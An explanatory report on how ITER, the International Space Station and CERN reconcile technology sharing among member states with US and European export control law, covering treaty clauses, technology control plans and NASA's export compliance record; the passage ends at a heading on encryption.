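# Technology control plans and export rules in ITER, the International Space Station and CERN

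## Three shared projects and the rules on exporting technology

ITER, the International Space Station and CERN are large scientific projects that groups of states, some of them military rivals, build, pay for and run together. Each state kept its own export control law when it joined. These laws require permission before listed goods, software or technical information go to foreign countries or foreign persons. Engineers therefore have to share enough to make one machine work, but need a government's permission to share anything on its lists. The projects usually reconcile sharing with export controls through treaty clauses, licences and technology control plans. A control plan is a document that names the controlled items on a project, the people who may see them, and the rules for marking, storing and checking them. Advocates of an AI laboratory run by several states often cite the three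 projects as precedents, especially CERN.

### What the projects are and who takes part

ITER is a fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. It is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets confine a gas of heavy hydrogen while it grows hot enough for the nuclei to fuse and release energy. ITER lists seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and the other six 9.1% each. Nine-tenths of the contributions are in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings that each member buys from its own industry through a body called a Domestic Agency. In return for its share, every member gets all of the scientific results and intellectual property that the project generates, so China, India, Russia and the United States all receive the same findings. Switzerland rejoined on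 1 January 2026 through the European agency. The United Kingdom left after Brexit, and ITER honours its existing British contracts but signs no new ones.

The International Space Station is a crewed laboratory in low Earth orbit. According to NASA, it has five partner agencies from 15 countries: NASA, Russia's Roscosmos, the European Space Agency, and the Japanese and Canadian space agencies. The first element was launched in 1998, and crews have lived on board continuously since 2000. Each agency maintains the hardware it supplied and pays for its own part, and the partners settle many shared costs by barter. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put NASA's own spending in 2026 at about $3 billion a year, some 60% of it for carrying crew and cargo. The partners include two rivals, the United States and Russia. Russia joined in 1993, nine years after the programme began. China is not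 a partner and has its own station. In July 2026 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, announced that the United States and Russia had agreed to keep operating the station together through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026).

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle-physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border near Geneva. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, collides beams of protons so that physicists can study the particles produced. Twelve states signed its convention in 1953, and CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25, all of them European except Israel. The member states pay for the laboratory and its accelerators, contributing CHF 1.23 billion in 2026. Germany contributes 20%, the United Kingdom 15% and France 13%, according to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*. Associate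 members, including India, Pakistan and Ukraine, add about CHF 44 million. Funding agencies in member and non-member countries finance and build the detectors for the experiments, and CERN covers only part of the cost. This arrangement allows the United States, an observer that pays no membership fee, to be one of CERN's heaviest users.

CERN has a wider range of nationalities than the other two projects. CERN (2025) counted about 12,400 users at the end of 2024, sorted by the location of their home institutes. US institutes employed 2,101 of them, more than the institutes of any member state, and Chinese institutes employed 472. Another 305 came from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, whose observer status CERN's Council had suspended in March 2022. Institutes in India employed 158 users, those in Pakistan 35, those in Israel 75 and those in Iran 18. These figures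 don't show citizenship, which usually matters more under export law. A Chinese citizen at an American university, for example, is counted under the United States.

### Lists and licences

In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List, and related services and technical data. An exporter first has to work out which department has jurisdiction, because the two sets of rules differ on almost every later point.

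Under the Commerce Department's rules, an exporter generally starts by looking for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a number and gives the reasons for control. A country chart then shows whether those reasons require a licence for the destination. The exporter must also check who will receive the item and how it will be used, because use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or in missiles requires a licence even for items that otherwise need none. A licence exception may apply. Items that fall under the EAR but match no entry on the list are classed as EAR99, and most of these can go to most countries without a licence.

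A licence is the government's written permission for a particular export. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), an audit of technology transfers to the space station, gives examples of exports that did and did not need one. Between April 1995 and May 1999, the Commerce Department issued NASA nine individual licences for the station, six for shipments to Russia, two to Italy and one to Germany. They covered items such as onboard control computers, memory chips and docking hardware. In 1998 NASA also sent Russia a laptop, a Nikon lens, a bar code reader and some handrails for spacewalk training without a licence.

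The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) sets one list of dual-use items for all member states and requires exporters to get authorisation from a national authority before sending anything on it out of the Union, whether by truck, e-mail or telephone. Switzerland, which is outside the Union, licenses dual-use exports under its own Goods Control Act. A listed component sent from Italy to ITER in France stays inside the EU and needs authorisation only if it is also on a much shorter list of especially sensitive items, but the same component sent to the Swiss side of CERN is an export.

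### When a conversation is an export

Under US law, technology can be exported without crossing a border. BIS's *Export*, the definition applied by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Release*, a release includes spoken and written exchanges, as well as letting a foreign person inspect an item if the inspection reveals the technology. If an engineer in Tennessee explains a controlled manufacturing process to a visiting Chinese colleague, the engineer has exported it to China.

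The rule does not apply when the listener is a US citizen, a permanent resident or a person with protected status, such as a refugee, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. For other listeners, the engineer needs a licence only if shipping the same technology to the listener's country would need one. Engineers can normally share unlisted technology with colleagues on the same terms as they could post it.

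The EAR and ITAR define a listener's country differently. Under the EAR, the Commerce Department considers only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, the State Department considers every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency, according to the ITAR text on CustomsMobile. Sharing controlled information with a French engineer who gave up Iranian citizenship is therefore an export to France under the EAR, but to both France and Iran under the ITAR. In a project that recruits from dozens of countries, this difference can decide who may attend a meeting.

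ITAR also controls assistance more extensively, treating a "defense service" performed for a foreign person as an export wherever it takes place. According to Lexaris' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, a licence to export technical data does not by itself permit technical assistance or production abroad, which also need State's approval. A US company that wants to work with a foreign partner over months normally uses a technical assistance agreement (TAA), a State-approved contract that lets the company share ITAR-controlled information and services with the foreign parties named in it.

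European law is less strict on this point. Its rules on technical assistance cover passing on "working knowledge or skills" and can apply to helping a non-EU resident who is visiting the Union. But the assistance needs authorisation only if it is linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt. A French engineer and a Chinese engineer at Cadarache can therefore generally discuss a French component without authorisation, but they may need a US licence to discuss an American one, because US rules on release also apply outside the United States.

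### Published information and fundamental research

Both US systems exclude information that is already public. Without that exclusion, the rules would cover ordinary science and CERN could hardly function. ITAR's definition of technical data, in eCFR's *Technical data*, covers any information needed to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article. It excludes general scientific and engineering principles taught in schools and universities, and anything in the public domain. Public domain here includes books on open sale, library holdings, patents, and talks at conferences in the United States that the public can attend.

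A separate exclusion covers unpublished research results. Under BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, such results fall outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". The exclusion therefore depends on the terms under which people work and hardly at all on the subject. If two groups did the same experiment on the same magnet, but one group's sponsor could veto publication, only that group would lose the exclusion.

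A sponsor may briefly delay publication to protect a patent or to check that the draft does not contain its own confidential data, without bringing the result under the EAR. If the researchers or their employer decide to keep a result to themselves, however, the EAR applies to it from that moment until the restriction ends. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, also tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the citizenship of the research team.

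The exclusion has two gaps that matter for shared machines. It covers the results of research but not the technology used to do it, so controlled technology that a company lends to a research team remains controlled. It also covers only information, not equipment. For example, Berkeley Lab works with other US laboratories on superconducting magnets for an upgrade of CERN's collider. What physicists learn from the magnets can be free of export controls, but shipping a magnet still requires export review.

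ITAR's exclusion for fundamental research is much narrower than the EAR's because it covers only work at accredited universities in the United States, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*. Research at CERN or ITER cannot qualify, however open it is. Scientists there would have to actually publish information to free it from ITAR controls.

### Which American rules applied to which project

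ITAR, the stricter and better-known system, was not the main obstacle in all three projects. For ITER, the best evidence is *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012), a notice to American vendors and universities from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which manages the US share of the project. According to the notice, jurisdiction over ITER items "resides primarily with the Department of Commerce", with a number of cases falling to the Department of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The US project office had asked Commerce for rulings on particular systems, and the notice reprints one from October 2007 on the equipment that recovers unburnt deuterium and tritium from the tokamak's exhaust. Commerce answered within two days and put the system in EAR99, the residual class, even though tritium is also used in nuclear weapons.

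Items classified as EAR99 were still subject to restrictions on who could receive them. Oak Ridge warned that several partners had representatives at ITER whose home institutions were on the US government's lists of concern, so exports to them, including conversations, had to meet extra requirements. The national laboratories had obtained licences to transfer technology to the ITER Organization, its partners and those representatives. The notice is from 2012 and the ruling on the exhaust system is older, so Commerce might classify an ITER component differently today.

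ITAR did matter for the space station because rockets, many spacecraft parts and some electronics were on the Munitions List. NASA itself still dealt almost entirely with Commerce, and GAO found that by late 1999 State had not issued the agency a single licence for the station. ITAR mainly burdened the companies that designed and built the hardware, because they needed their own approval from State before their engineers could work with Russian, European or Japanese counterparts. GAO's figure excludes those company approvals.

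The one ITAR breach that GAO reported also began with a supplier. In January 1997 NASA sent Russia radiation-hardened electronic parts without the required State licence. The manufacturer had misclassified the parts, a NASA contractor's supplier passed on the classification, and NASA relied on it without checking. The error was understandable, because similar parts could fall under either department. One of the nine Commerce licences was for radiation-hardened optical couplers, also for Russia. The division between the departments has since partly changed, and the current EAR has provisions on spacecraft that are subject to Commerce's rules.

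### An object, its design data and the know-how to make it

The rules described so far do not distinguish between three things that a member of a shared project may want to protect. The first is the object itself, such as a superconducting magnet coil. The second is its design data, such as drawings, dimensions, materials and test results. The third is know-how, the practical knowledge of how to make the object, which firms often keep secret and sometimes never write down. Many of ITER's coils use a compound of niobium and tin that becomes brittle once it has formed, so manufacturers wind the cable first and then bake it for weeks. A rival could learn little from a drawing, or from the finished coil, about how to bake a coil weighing many tonnes without spoiling it.

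US export law makes this distinction, though not always in these words. Oak Ridge told its vendors that ITER design information already in the public domain was not controlled, but that refinements of the design and "production know-how" could be. Commerce's 2007 ruling on the exhaust system makes a similar division, with one entry for materials and equipment and another for technology. The technology entry covers development and use but does not mention production.

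Objects, drawings and know-how also escape control in different ways. An object can be accounted for. When NASA discovered its mistake with the radiation-hardened parts, it wrote to the Russian company that had them, and the company told it where each part was and how it was being used. NASA took this on trust. Nobody can account for a drawing in this way, because a recipient can copy it and still return the original. Know-how is harder to steal from a distance than objects or drawings, because people and factories hold it, but once an engineer has learned it, no government can get it back.

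## What the treaties oblige members to hand over

The founding treaties of the International Space Station, ITER and CERN all require members to share technology or information, but let them withhold what their own law or security requires them to protect. How much a partner can count on receiving therefore depends on the wording of the duty and how broad the exception is.

### The space station's duty to transfer

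Fifteen governments signed the station's Intergovernmental Agreement in January 1998. Article 19, which the Japanese space agency, JAXA, has put online as *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*, requires each partner to transfer the technical data and goods that both sender and recipient consider necessary for its space agency to do its job on the station. If NASA asked for drawings of a Russian thruster and the Russian agency thought NASA didn't need them, the duty would not apply, and Russia could refuse without citing any law. Partners also undertake to answer requests quickly, but they don't have to agree to them.

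Article 19 does not require a state to make a transfer "in contravention of its national laws or regulations", even when both sides think the transfer necessary. The way the United States approved the agreement made such an exception hard to avoid. Ferrazzani and Farand, two European Space Agency (ESA) lawyers who witnessed the negotiations, explain in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* that the United States concluded the agreement without asking the Senate to ratify it as a treaty. Its negotiators therefore had to keep every provision in line with existing US law, and a duty that overrode ITAR would have needed new legislation.

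The duty binds governments and their agencies, but not companies. The drafters expected companies to exchange data directly, and the partners promised only to do their best to process applications for those exchanges quickly. National law otherwise governs these exchanges. Since companies built much of the hardware, a large part of the technical data exchanged fell outside the duty.

Under Article 19, data that the partners need for interface, integration and safety work "shall normally" be transferred without the restrictions on use that the article otherwise allows. Interface data are what two parties need to make their parts fit and work together safely, such as the dimensions of a docking port or the voltage of a power line. Connecting two modules doesn't usually require detailed design or manufacturing data, such as how each hull was welded. If the work does require such data, the sender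 must still provide them but may attach conditions. The exception for national law covers the whole article, so a state can withhold even interface data if its law forbids exporting them.

The agreement leaves the details to memoranda between the space agencies. Under NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998) with the Russian Space Agency, now Roscosmos, each agency must give the other the information on system requirements, interfaces, design and operations that the other needs to work out how the hardware will affect the station. Each must also supply, on request, the tests and results that show its side of a shared interface is as agreed. The two agencies write and sign the interface control documents together. For training, each gives the other simulators and mathematical models of its modules. These models let a crew practise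 with a system without showing them how to manufacture it. The memorandum is subject to the Intergovernmental Agreement, so its obligations do not override the exception for national law.

### Marking and reuse

A sender that wants to limit what happens to its material has to mark it or identify it in some other way. Article 19 provides for three markings:

- Export-controlled data and goods. The notice can state that the recipient agency may use them only for its station work, and that nobody except the agency and its contractors may use them without the sending state's written permission.
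- Proprietary data, meaning commercially confidential information. The conditions are similar and also cover copying and disclosure.
- Classified data and goods. Both sides must agree to the transfer, and the sender can insist on a separate security agreement. The recipient must protect the material at least as strictly as the sender does.

The recipient must follow the notice and write its terms into contracts and subcontracts. It gains no rights beyond the permitted use, so a Russian contractor could not use a marked American drawing to improve a Russian satellite. These duties continue even if a state leaves the project.

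The system depends on the sender remembering to mark material. The treaty does not restrict unmarked material, although national law may. The system also depends on the recipient's honesty, because Article 19 gives the sender no right to inspect. NASA was in this position when it took the Russian company's word about the radiation-hardened parts.

### Agreements that run through NASA

The Intergovernmental Agreement joins all the partners, but the memoranda under it are bilateral. NASA signed one each with ESA, the Canadian and Russian agencies and the government of Japan, and the others have no equivalent memoranda with one another. Ferrazzani and Farand call this a "hub and spokes" system, with NASA as the hub. In 1986 the United States wanted the government-level agreement to be a series of bilateral agreements too. The other governments found this impractical, and the United States accepted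 a single text at the end of 1987. In December 1996 the negotiators agreed that NASA must be a party to every "implementing arrangement", the lowest layer of agreement, which fills in the details of a memorandum.

As a result, NASA sees more of the station's technology than any other partner. It writes the overall specification from information that all the partners provide, and chairs the board that controls changes to the interfaces. Russia takes part in the others' technical reviews through NASA, which promises to arrange this where either agency needs it to do its job. Europe, Japan and Canada can likewise obtain information from Russia for their reviews. Article 19 applies between any two partners, so ESA can also send Russia a request directly. But what counts as necessary under the article depends on each agency's responsibilities under the memoranda, which are promises made to NASA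 or by it.

If Russia gives NASA a drawing marked as export-controlled, with the usual conditions, NASA needs Russia's written permission before showing it to ESA. Sharing is less restricted within Europe, where a transfer to ESA counts as a transfer to all the European partner states and ESA's station contractors unless the sender specifies otherwise at the time.

Partners may also take steps to keep their data confidential when the data pass through another partner's communications network. NASA's memorandum with Russia makes an exception for data needed for safe operations, which partners must make available but may use only for safety.

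Some agencies have made agreements with each other outside this structure, particularly on experiments. Ferrazzani and Farand write that it is unclear how far the Intergovernmental Agreement's rules apply to these agreements, though they report no unsolvable problems so far. Data that two agencies exchange under such an agreement may be protected only by its terms.

### ITER's equal sharing and its exception

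ITER's treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), has a more ambitious rule on sharing. Under Article 10, the members and the ITER Organization must support "the widest appropriate dissemination" of the information and intellectual property they generate in the project, and must apply the rule equally and without discrimination. An annex sets out who may use which intellectual property. The ITER Organization must also ensure that scientific results are published or otherwise made widely available after a reasonable time for obtaining patents or similar protection.

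Article 20 allows members to use material, equipment and technology from the project only for peaceful purposes, and forbids them to pass these to any third party for nuclear weapons or other non-peaceful uses. Several members have nuclear weapons, and the article leaves them free to use technology they acquired or developed independently of ITER for their own purposes. It may be hard to tell which technology is independent. A government laboratory that improved its handling of tritium after working on ITER could say that the improvement was its own, and Article 20 provides no inspectors to check. It asks members to take "appropriate measures" and to consult each other.

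Under paragraph 5 of the same article, no member has to hand over anything if doing so would break its "national export control or related laws and regulations". This conflicts with Article 10 whenever a member's law allows it to send a design to one partner but not to another. If US law allowed the export of a design to Japan but not to China, equal treatment under Article 10 would require the United States to give it to both.

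The text favours export law, because paragraph 5 applies to the whole agreement and Article 10 begins with the words "Subject to this Agreement". Paragraph 5 mentions only material, equipment and technology, while Article 10 deals with information and intellectual property. This difference matters little, because export laws generally treat the information needed to make or use a controlled item as technology. Nothing in Article 20 requires a member that cannot give the design to China to withhold it from everyone else. Doing so would treat the other members equally, but it would defeat the purpose of sharing widely.

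Equal treatment still has some force where export law does not apply. A member that is legally free to share a result cannot use paragraph 5 to keep it from one partner in order to protect its own industry.

Akko Maas, ITER's export control officer, read the treaty the same way. In *Export Control* (Maas, 2013), a conference talk giving his personal views, he described Article 20 as acknowledging the "primacy" of members' export laws. ITER's Council, in which all the members sit, has a working group on export control, but Maas noted that it does not interfere with members' own procedures. The Council can propose adding new technology to international control lists, which matters because ITER may itself invent things that need controlling. Proposals must be unanimous, so any member can block one.

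### CERN's duty to publish

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) places its main duty on the laboratory, which "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or make them generally available. The military ban covers CERN's own work, whereas ITER's treaty restricts how members use the technology. Such a restriction would mean little at CERN, since anyone can read a published result and apply it as they like. The Convention does not define "results", so it leaves open whether they include the design of a magnet or only the measurements physicists make with it.

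The member states have a milder duty to "facilitate" the exchange of people and of relevant scientific and technical information. They can still apply their immigration laws, and each may withhold information if it considers that sharing it would harm its security interests. This security exception applies only to the paragraph on exchanges, so the Convention gives no member a right to stop CERN from publishing its own results on security grounds.

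### How far the exceptions reach

All three treaties let each state refuse to share technology it already holds, but they differ in the scope of that right and the reasons a state must give.

| | Space station | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for withholding | Any national law or regulation | Export control or related law | The state considers that sharing would harm its security |
| Duties that the exception limits | Article 19, on data and goods | The whole agreement | The exchange of people and information |
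| Last step in a dispute | Arbitration or similar, if the parties agree to it | Arbitration or similar, if the parties agree to it | International Court of Justice, unless the parties agree on another method |

A state must point to a law to refuse a transfer at ITER or on the station, but not at CERN. The difference is smaller in practice than on paper, because each state writes its own export law and can add items to its lists. A transfer that needs a licence is illegal until the government grants one, so a licensing official can create the legal ground for a refusal by turning down an application. The need to cite a law still prevents a member from relying on the exception simply because it prefers to keep something to itself.

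### What a refused partner can do

A station partner that cannot get the data it wants can raise the matter with the other agency, then with the heads of the two agencies. Under Article 23 of the agreement (a schedule to Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act*, 1999), it can also request talks between governments, which the other side must accept promptly. If the talks fail, the partners "may" go to conciliation, mediation or arbitration, but only in a form they agree on. In 1988 Canada and the European governments exchanged letters confirming that they were willing to submit disputes to arbitration. According to Ferrazzani and Farand, they did not repeat the exchange when they signed the 1998 agreement.

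A claim for compensation would probably fail too, even if a partner had lost a year waiting for a drawing, because the partner states waived almost all claims against each other for damage arising from station work, including lost revenue. The waiver does not cover intellectual property claims, so a partner could still sue another for misusing its proprietary drawing.

A partner that is refused data has its best leverage in its own hardware. Under NASA's memorandum with Russia, either agency can decline to carry out a disputed decision on its own elements during an appeal or consultation. NASA also has to certify that the elements are acceptable for assembly in orbit, which it could hardly do without the interface data. These provisions give both sides a reason to hand over what the station needs to function, but do little for a partner that wants to learn how something is made. Ferrazzani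 and Farand wrote in 2014 that the partners had taken decisions "without a trace of dispute". They were insiders, and an absence of formal disputes does not mean that every request for data succeeded.

ITER's procedure has deadlines but is no more binding. Either party can ask the chair of the Council to mediate, or another member's representative if the chair's government is involved. The mediation meeting must begin within 30 days of the request and end within another 60. The mediator then recommends a solution, which the parties can reject.

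Disputes about the CERN Convention go to the International Court of Justice if the Council cannot settle them, and a two-thirds majority of all member states can expel a member that fails to meet its obligations. A refusal on security grounds would still be difficult to challenge, because the Convention lets each state judge for itself what is contrary to its security. The United States and China are not members, so they do not owe these duties and have no right to enforce them.

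Because its remedies were so limited, ITER tried to find problems before a shipment was due. In ITER's *Anything to declare?*, Maas described checking the machine's parts against each country's control lists, for fear that customs officers would stop one on its way to the site. ITER's *Export Control Working Group meets in Tokyo* (2010) reports that the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies had drafted their own lists of items that might be subject to control, and that ITER planned to harmonise them. Exporting governments also wanted assurances from the recipient. By December 2013 the ITER Organization had issued 20 signed end-user certificates, in which it stated how it would use an item and promised not to pass it on.

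## Technology control plans and licences in practice

A licence permits an export, and a technology control plan sets out how the people involved will stay within the licence. The most detailed public instructions for writing such plans are American. The Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that reviews these plans, published *Technology Transfer Control Plan Guidelines* (2021) for companies that build or launch spacecraft with foreign partners. NASA (2018) wrote an operations manual for its own staff, with sample plans for an imaginary X-ray telescope. Neither document shows how well people follow the plans. The best evidence on that is GAO's 1999 audit of the space station.

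### When a project needs a plan

A US company needs a control plan when the State or Commerce Department makes one a condition of its licence. The company writes the plan, and the Defense Technology Security Administration must approve it before the company exports anything under the licence. The company first uploads its licence, technical assistance agreement and statement of work to an online system called Spacelink, followed by a draft plan and then the final text. It should revise the plan as the project moves from marketing to the post-launch review. If the plan permits something that the licence forbids, the licence prevails.

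NASA requires a plan for every programme in which it will transfer controlled items to foreign participants. It also requires one for any visit of 30 days or more by a foreign national, unless the visitor will see nothing controlled. Project managers write both the programme plans, which cover a whole project, and the individual plans, which cover one person. The export administrator and security chief at the NASA centre then review them, along with the chief information officer if the visitor will use NASA's computer systems.

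NASA has stricter rules for visitors from "designated countries". The United States either has no diplomatic relations with these countries, sanctions them, considers them supporters of terrorism or has concerns about their missile technology. A visitor from one of them who will see controlled information always needs an individual plan and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. For visitors from elsewhere, NASA can attach a list of names and roles to the programme plan instead.

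### Classifying items and choosing an authorisation

The project team begins by listing the hardware, software, data and services that foreign participants will need, and classifies each one under the Munitions List or the Commerce Control List. When NASA buys equipment, the contract should require the seller to supply the classification. When NASA builds something or writes a document itself, the team classifies it immediately. The team adds items to the list and removes them throughout the project.

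A classification can depend on small details. In *Export Control Requirements for Tritium Processing Design and R&D*, Hollis and Maynard (2015) reviewed the Commerce list on behalf of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on ITER's tritium plant. One entry covers certain valves that are at least 5 millimetres across, have a bellows seal, and are made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. Tritium researchers use many bellows valves, but these are generally made of stainless steel, so the entry does not cover them. It would cover a nickel-lined valve of the same size and design.

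Once the team knows the classification, it chooses the legal authority for each transfer. In NASA's example, the agency shares the telescope with the European, French and Italian space agencies, and has to send some of its cryocoolers (very cold refrigerators for use in space) to the Netherlands.

| What NASA transfers | Control list | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Cryocoolers | Munitions List | State Department licence |
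| Operating manual and code for the cryocoolers | Munitions List | ITAR exemption, with a notice against passing them on |
| Laser diagnostic equipment and its manual | Commerce Control List | No licence needed, but the same notice |
| Technical data discussed in meetings | Munitions List | ITAR exemption for US government agencies, recorded in the minutes |

The notice on the laser equipment comes from NASA's agreement with the European Space Agency. Export law would have allowed the equipment to be shipped without a licence. For the cryocoolers in the specimen, NASA is to apply to the State Department by 1 September 2023 for a shipment due by 1 April 2024, seven months later. NASA's contractors must apply for their own technical assistance agreements.

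### Who may see what

Under the Pentagon's guidelines, a plan lists every company and agency that signed the agreement, with its country and role. A foreign person who does not represent a foreign signatory may not see controlled items or data or sit in on a meeting, even as a silent observer. Americans from firms outside the agreement may attend by invitation but may not take part in the technical discussion. An American who works for a foreign company counts as a foreign person. Employees whose nationality differs from their employer's country also need authorisation, and sometimes a non-disclosure agreement.

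NASA's individual plans list the rooms a visitor may use. The sample plan covers a German engineer from the European Space Agency, who may use an office and a lunch room in one building and two rooms in the next, where the telescope is being assembled and tested. He needs an escort in all other buildings. The plan also lists the controlled items he may see and the computer systems he may use. A separate access control plan lists the facilities and data he may request, but he must apply for each one. He signs a statement that NASA has briefed him on these rules and that he will not pass anything on without written approval. NASA also tells the Americans working in those rooms that a foreign visitor has access.

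Visitors can learn about technology by looking at it. A large assembly hall may hold several customers' spacecraft, so a company must explain how it will stop each customer's engineers from seeing the others' spacecraft, for example with barriers. It must also describe its badges, its rules for phones and cameras, and what staff do when they find a visitor without the required escort.

### Marking, reviewing and storing

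Each controlled document needs a unique number. Its first page carries the licence number, the document number and a warning against sending the document to anyone else, and every page has a shorter notice at the foot. For each number, the company logs the Pentagon's approval and the firms and countries that may receive the document. The space station's treaty leaves the marking of material to the sender, and a company or agency uses a plan of this kind to make sure it marks material before sending it.

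Some licences also require the Pentagon to review controlled data before the company releases them, a review that can take up to ten business days. The Pentagon may waive it for repetitive documents or ones similar to those it has already approved. Test results are exempt, but a report that analyses the results, describes the test procedure or draws conclusions still needs review. This follows the difference between data and know-how, since vibration readings show a partner how a part behaved, but an engineer's analysis may show how to design a better one.

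Hardware that goes abroad for launch needs a separate security plan. Company staff must travel with the spacecraft and normally keep it in continuous sight, including while foreign customs officers clear it. They use tamper-evident seals and log each seal inspection. The company must say how long it will keep security video and how staff will avoid missing an intruder when they play it back at high speed. It may not store a spacecraft in a foreign country without the State Department's written approval. It also needs a plan for recovering the debris if the rocket fails.

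### Training and meetings

Everyone must complete training before taking part in an export, and the Pentagon recommends repeating it twice a year. Staff learn not to discuss controlled data in hotel lobbies, taxis and restaurants, and they learn how to question foreign partners. The Pentagon tells companies to ask general questions such as "How are you meeting my requirement?", because an engineer who asks "Have you considered…?" may give away a solution.

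The company appoints a chair for each technical meeting, who holds a copy of the licence and a list of the documents cleared for release. The chair opens by stating which licence applies. Participants sign a roster with their name, nationality and company. The chair must check anyone who arrives late, because the company must stop sharing technical data if an unauthorised foreign person walks in. Telephone and video calls follow similar rules.

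Many licences also give the Pentagon the right to send a monitor. Companies must give 40 business days' notice for launch activities, 21 for meetings overseas, seven for meetings in the United States and five for calls. The Pentagon then assigns a monitor or waives the right. Monitors don't normally review documents on the spot, but they check late changes to approved documents and sign off the minutes. In some programmes the company reimburses the government for this work.

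Monitoring may not cover every conversation. In programmes where the company does not reimburse the government for monitoring, it may not have to give notice of informal discussions, daily meetings and weekly progress meetings that stay within the approved data. Engineers are most likely to explain how they solved a problem in these conversations, where protection depends on training and the participants' own restraint. The rules are tighter after a launch failure, when discussing the cause generally requires a separate State Department licence because the answer could help another country build better rockets.

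NASA's checklist for hosts is similar. The host must send the list of foreign participants for approval at least two weeks before the meeting and circulate it to the American participants, who compare it with their own licences. For a video conference, a "trusted agent" at each site identifies the people in the room. Large meetings need someone at the door. Speakers may not show slides they bring on the day unless NASA has reviewed them.

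### Logs, audits and disclosures

A NASA employee who transfers controlled information must record who sent it, to whom and when, what it was, its title, how it was sent and under what authority. For a meeting, the minutes can serve as this record. The centre's export administrator can demand that the records be produced within three business days.

Each NASA centre audits its export controls every year. The auditor should have audit training, must not have done any of the work under review, and must not have their performance rated by anyone in the export control office. Auditors check a sample of cases to see whether staff followed the screening and licensing procedures. The Pentagon's outline has no section on internal audits and relies more on its monitors.

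Employees who suspect a breach must tell the export administrator, who prepares a statement within five days. Headquarters and the administrator then have 30 days to decide whether to notify State or Commerce, and a full report follows within 60 days of the first notice. Both departments may reduce penalties for organisations that come forward. Prompt reporting also gives the government a chance to limit the damage.

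### NASA's record on the station to 1999

NASA had no formal export control policy when the station programme began in 1984. A plan it issued in 1991, for an earlier design called Space Station Freedom, contained no procedure for deciding whether an item needed a licence. Russia's entry in 1993 made this gap more serious, and in 1994 NASA began work on a fuller plan with the State, Commerce and Defense departments. That plan was still a draft when GAO published its audit in 1999, though staff and contractors had been using it as guidance. NASA said it would finish the plan that month.

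Commerce had issued NASA nine individual licences for the station, but NASA's exports were more extensive than that number suggests. NASA amended the first licence six times, adding prototypes, flight computers and spare circuit boards for Russia. It also exported many items under licence exceptions, or without a licence because none was required. Each NASA centre kept its own records of these exports, and the station office could not readily give GAO a complete list.

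In May 1996 Commerce tried to simplify exports by giving NASA a special comprehensive licence, which let the agency and named contractors export any item on a pre-approved list without applying each time. Because Commerce would not review each shipment, NASA had to have its own checks. NASA used the licence once, to test its procedures, by sending an electrical power system to Japan and getting it back within 30 days. NASA officials told GAO that the list needed re-evaluation and that a new individual licence was easier to obtain than an amendment. Commerce replied that adding an item took a single form. The station kept needing items that were not on the list, and NASA chose to apply for them one at a time.

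### How NASA discovered the radiation-hardened parts

NASA relied on the manufacturer's mistaken classification when it sent the parts to Russia in January 1997. GAO attributed the error to regional office staff at the manufacturer and the supplier, who did not know that the parts were on the Munitions List. NASA's policy required it to classify the parts itself or make sure that its contractor had classified them properly, but it did neither.

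NASA discovered the mistake about 18 months later, in 1998, after a US company affiliated with a Russian one applied to State for a licence to export the same parts for work on Russia's Mir space station. In its application, the company wrongly stated that NASA had obtained a licence for the earlier shipment. State sent the application to NASA for comment in June, and NASA's reviewers realised that no such licence existed. Had the company not applied, or had State not consulted NASA, the error could have lasted much longer, because nobody had reason to recheck a part listed as needing no licence.

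NASA wrote to the State Department to admit the mistake and reminded the Russian agency and company that they could use the parts only in Russian components of the station. It then required a manufacturer's export office, rather than its sales office, to confirm the classification of commercially available items, and a NASA manager to take part in each decision. NASA also set up an export control council and began building a central database. These steps addressed the cause of the error, which was that each party in the chain had relied on the one before it.

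GAO reported no other breach, but NASA's audits were unlikely to find one. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, which runs the station programme, the auditors for 1997 and 1998 filled in a yes-or-no checklist and did not write the reports that NASA's rules required. They answered yes when asked whether the centre kept the records that Commerce required, without explaining how they knew. NASA's inspector general also found that the centre's auditor had not reviewed station exports, although these made up a significant share of the centre's exports. NASA's rules already called for checking samples of cases, but NASA carried them out poorly. Both the centre and the station office told headquarters that they had too few export control staff.

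Commerce reviewed NASA's controls in June 1998 and judged them adequate overall, but found that NASA had no formal procedure for checking that exports had reached their destination and that recipients were using them as agreed. NASA then wrote a procedure for checking where certain items were, but not how they were used. GAO acknowledged that the partners had signed memoranda promising to comply, but thought NASA still needed a way to know whether they did. The sample plans in NASA's 2018 manual also rely on signed promises and NASA's own records, and do not provide for inspecting how a partner uses an item.

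### Encryption on the station

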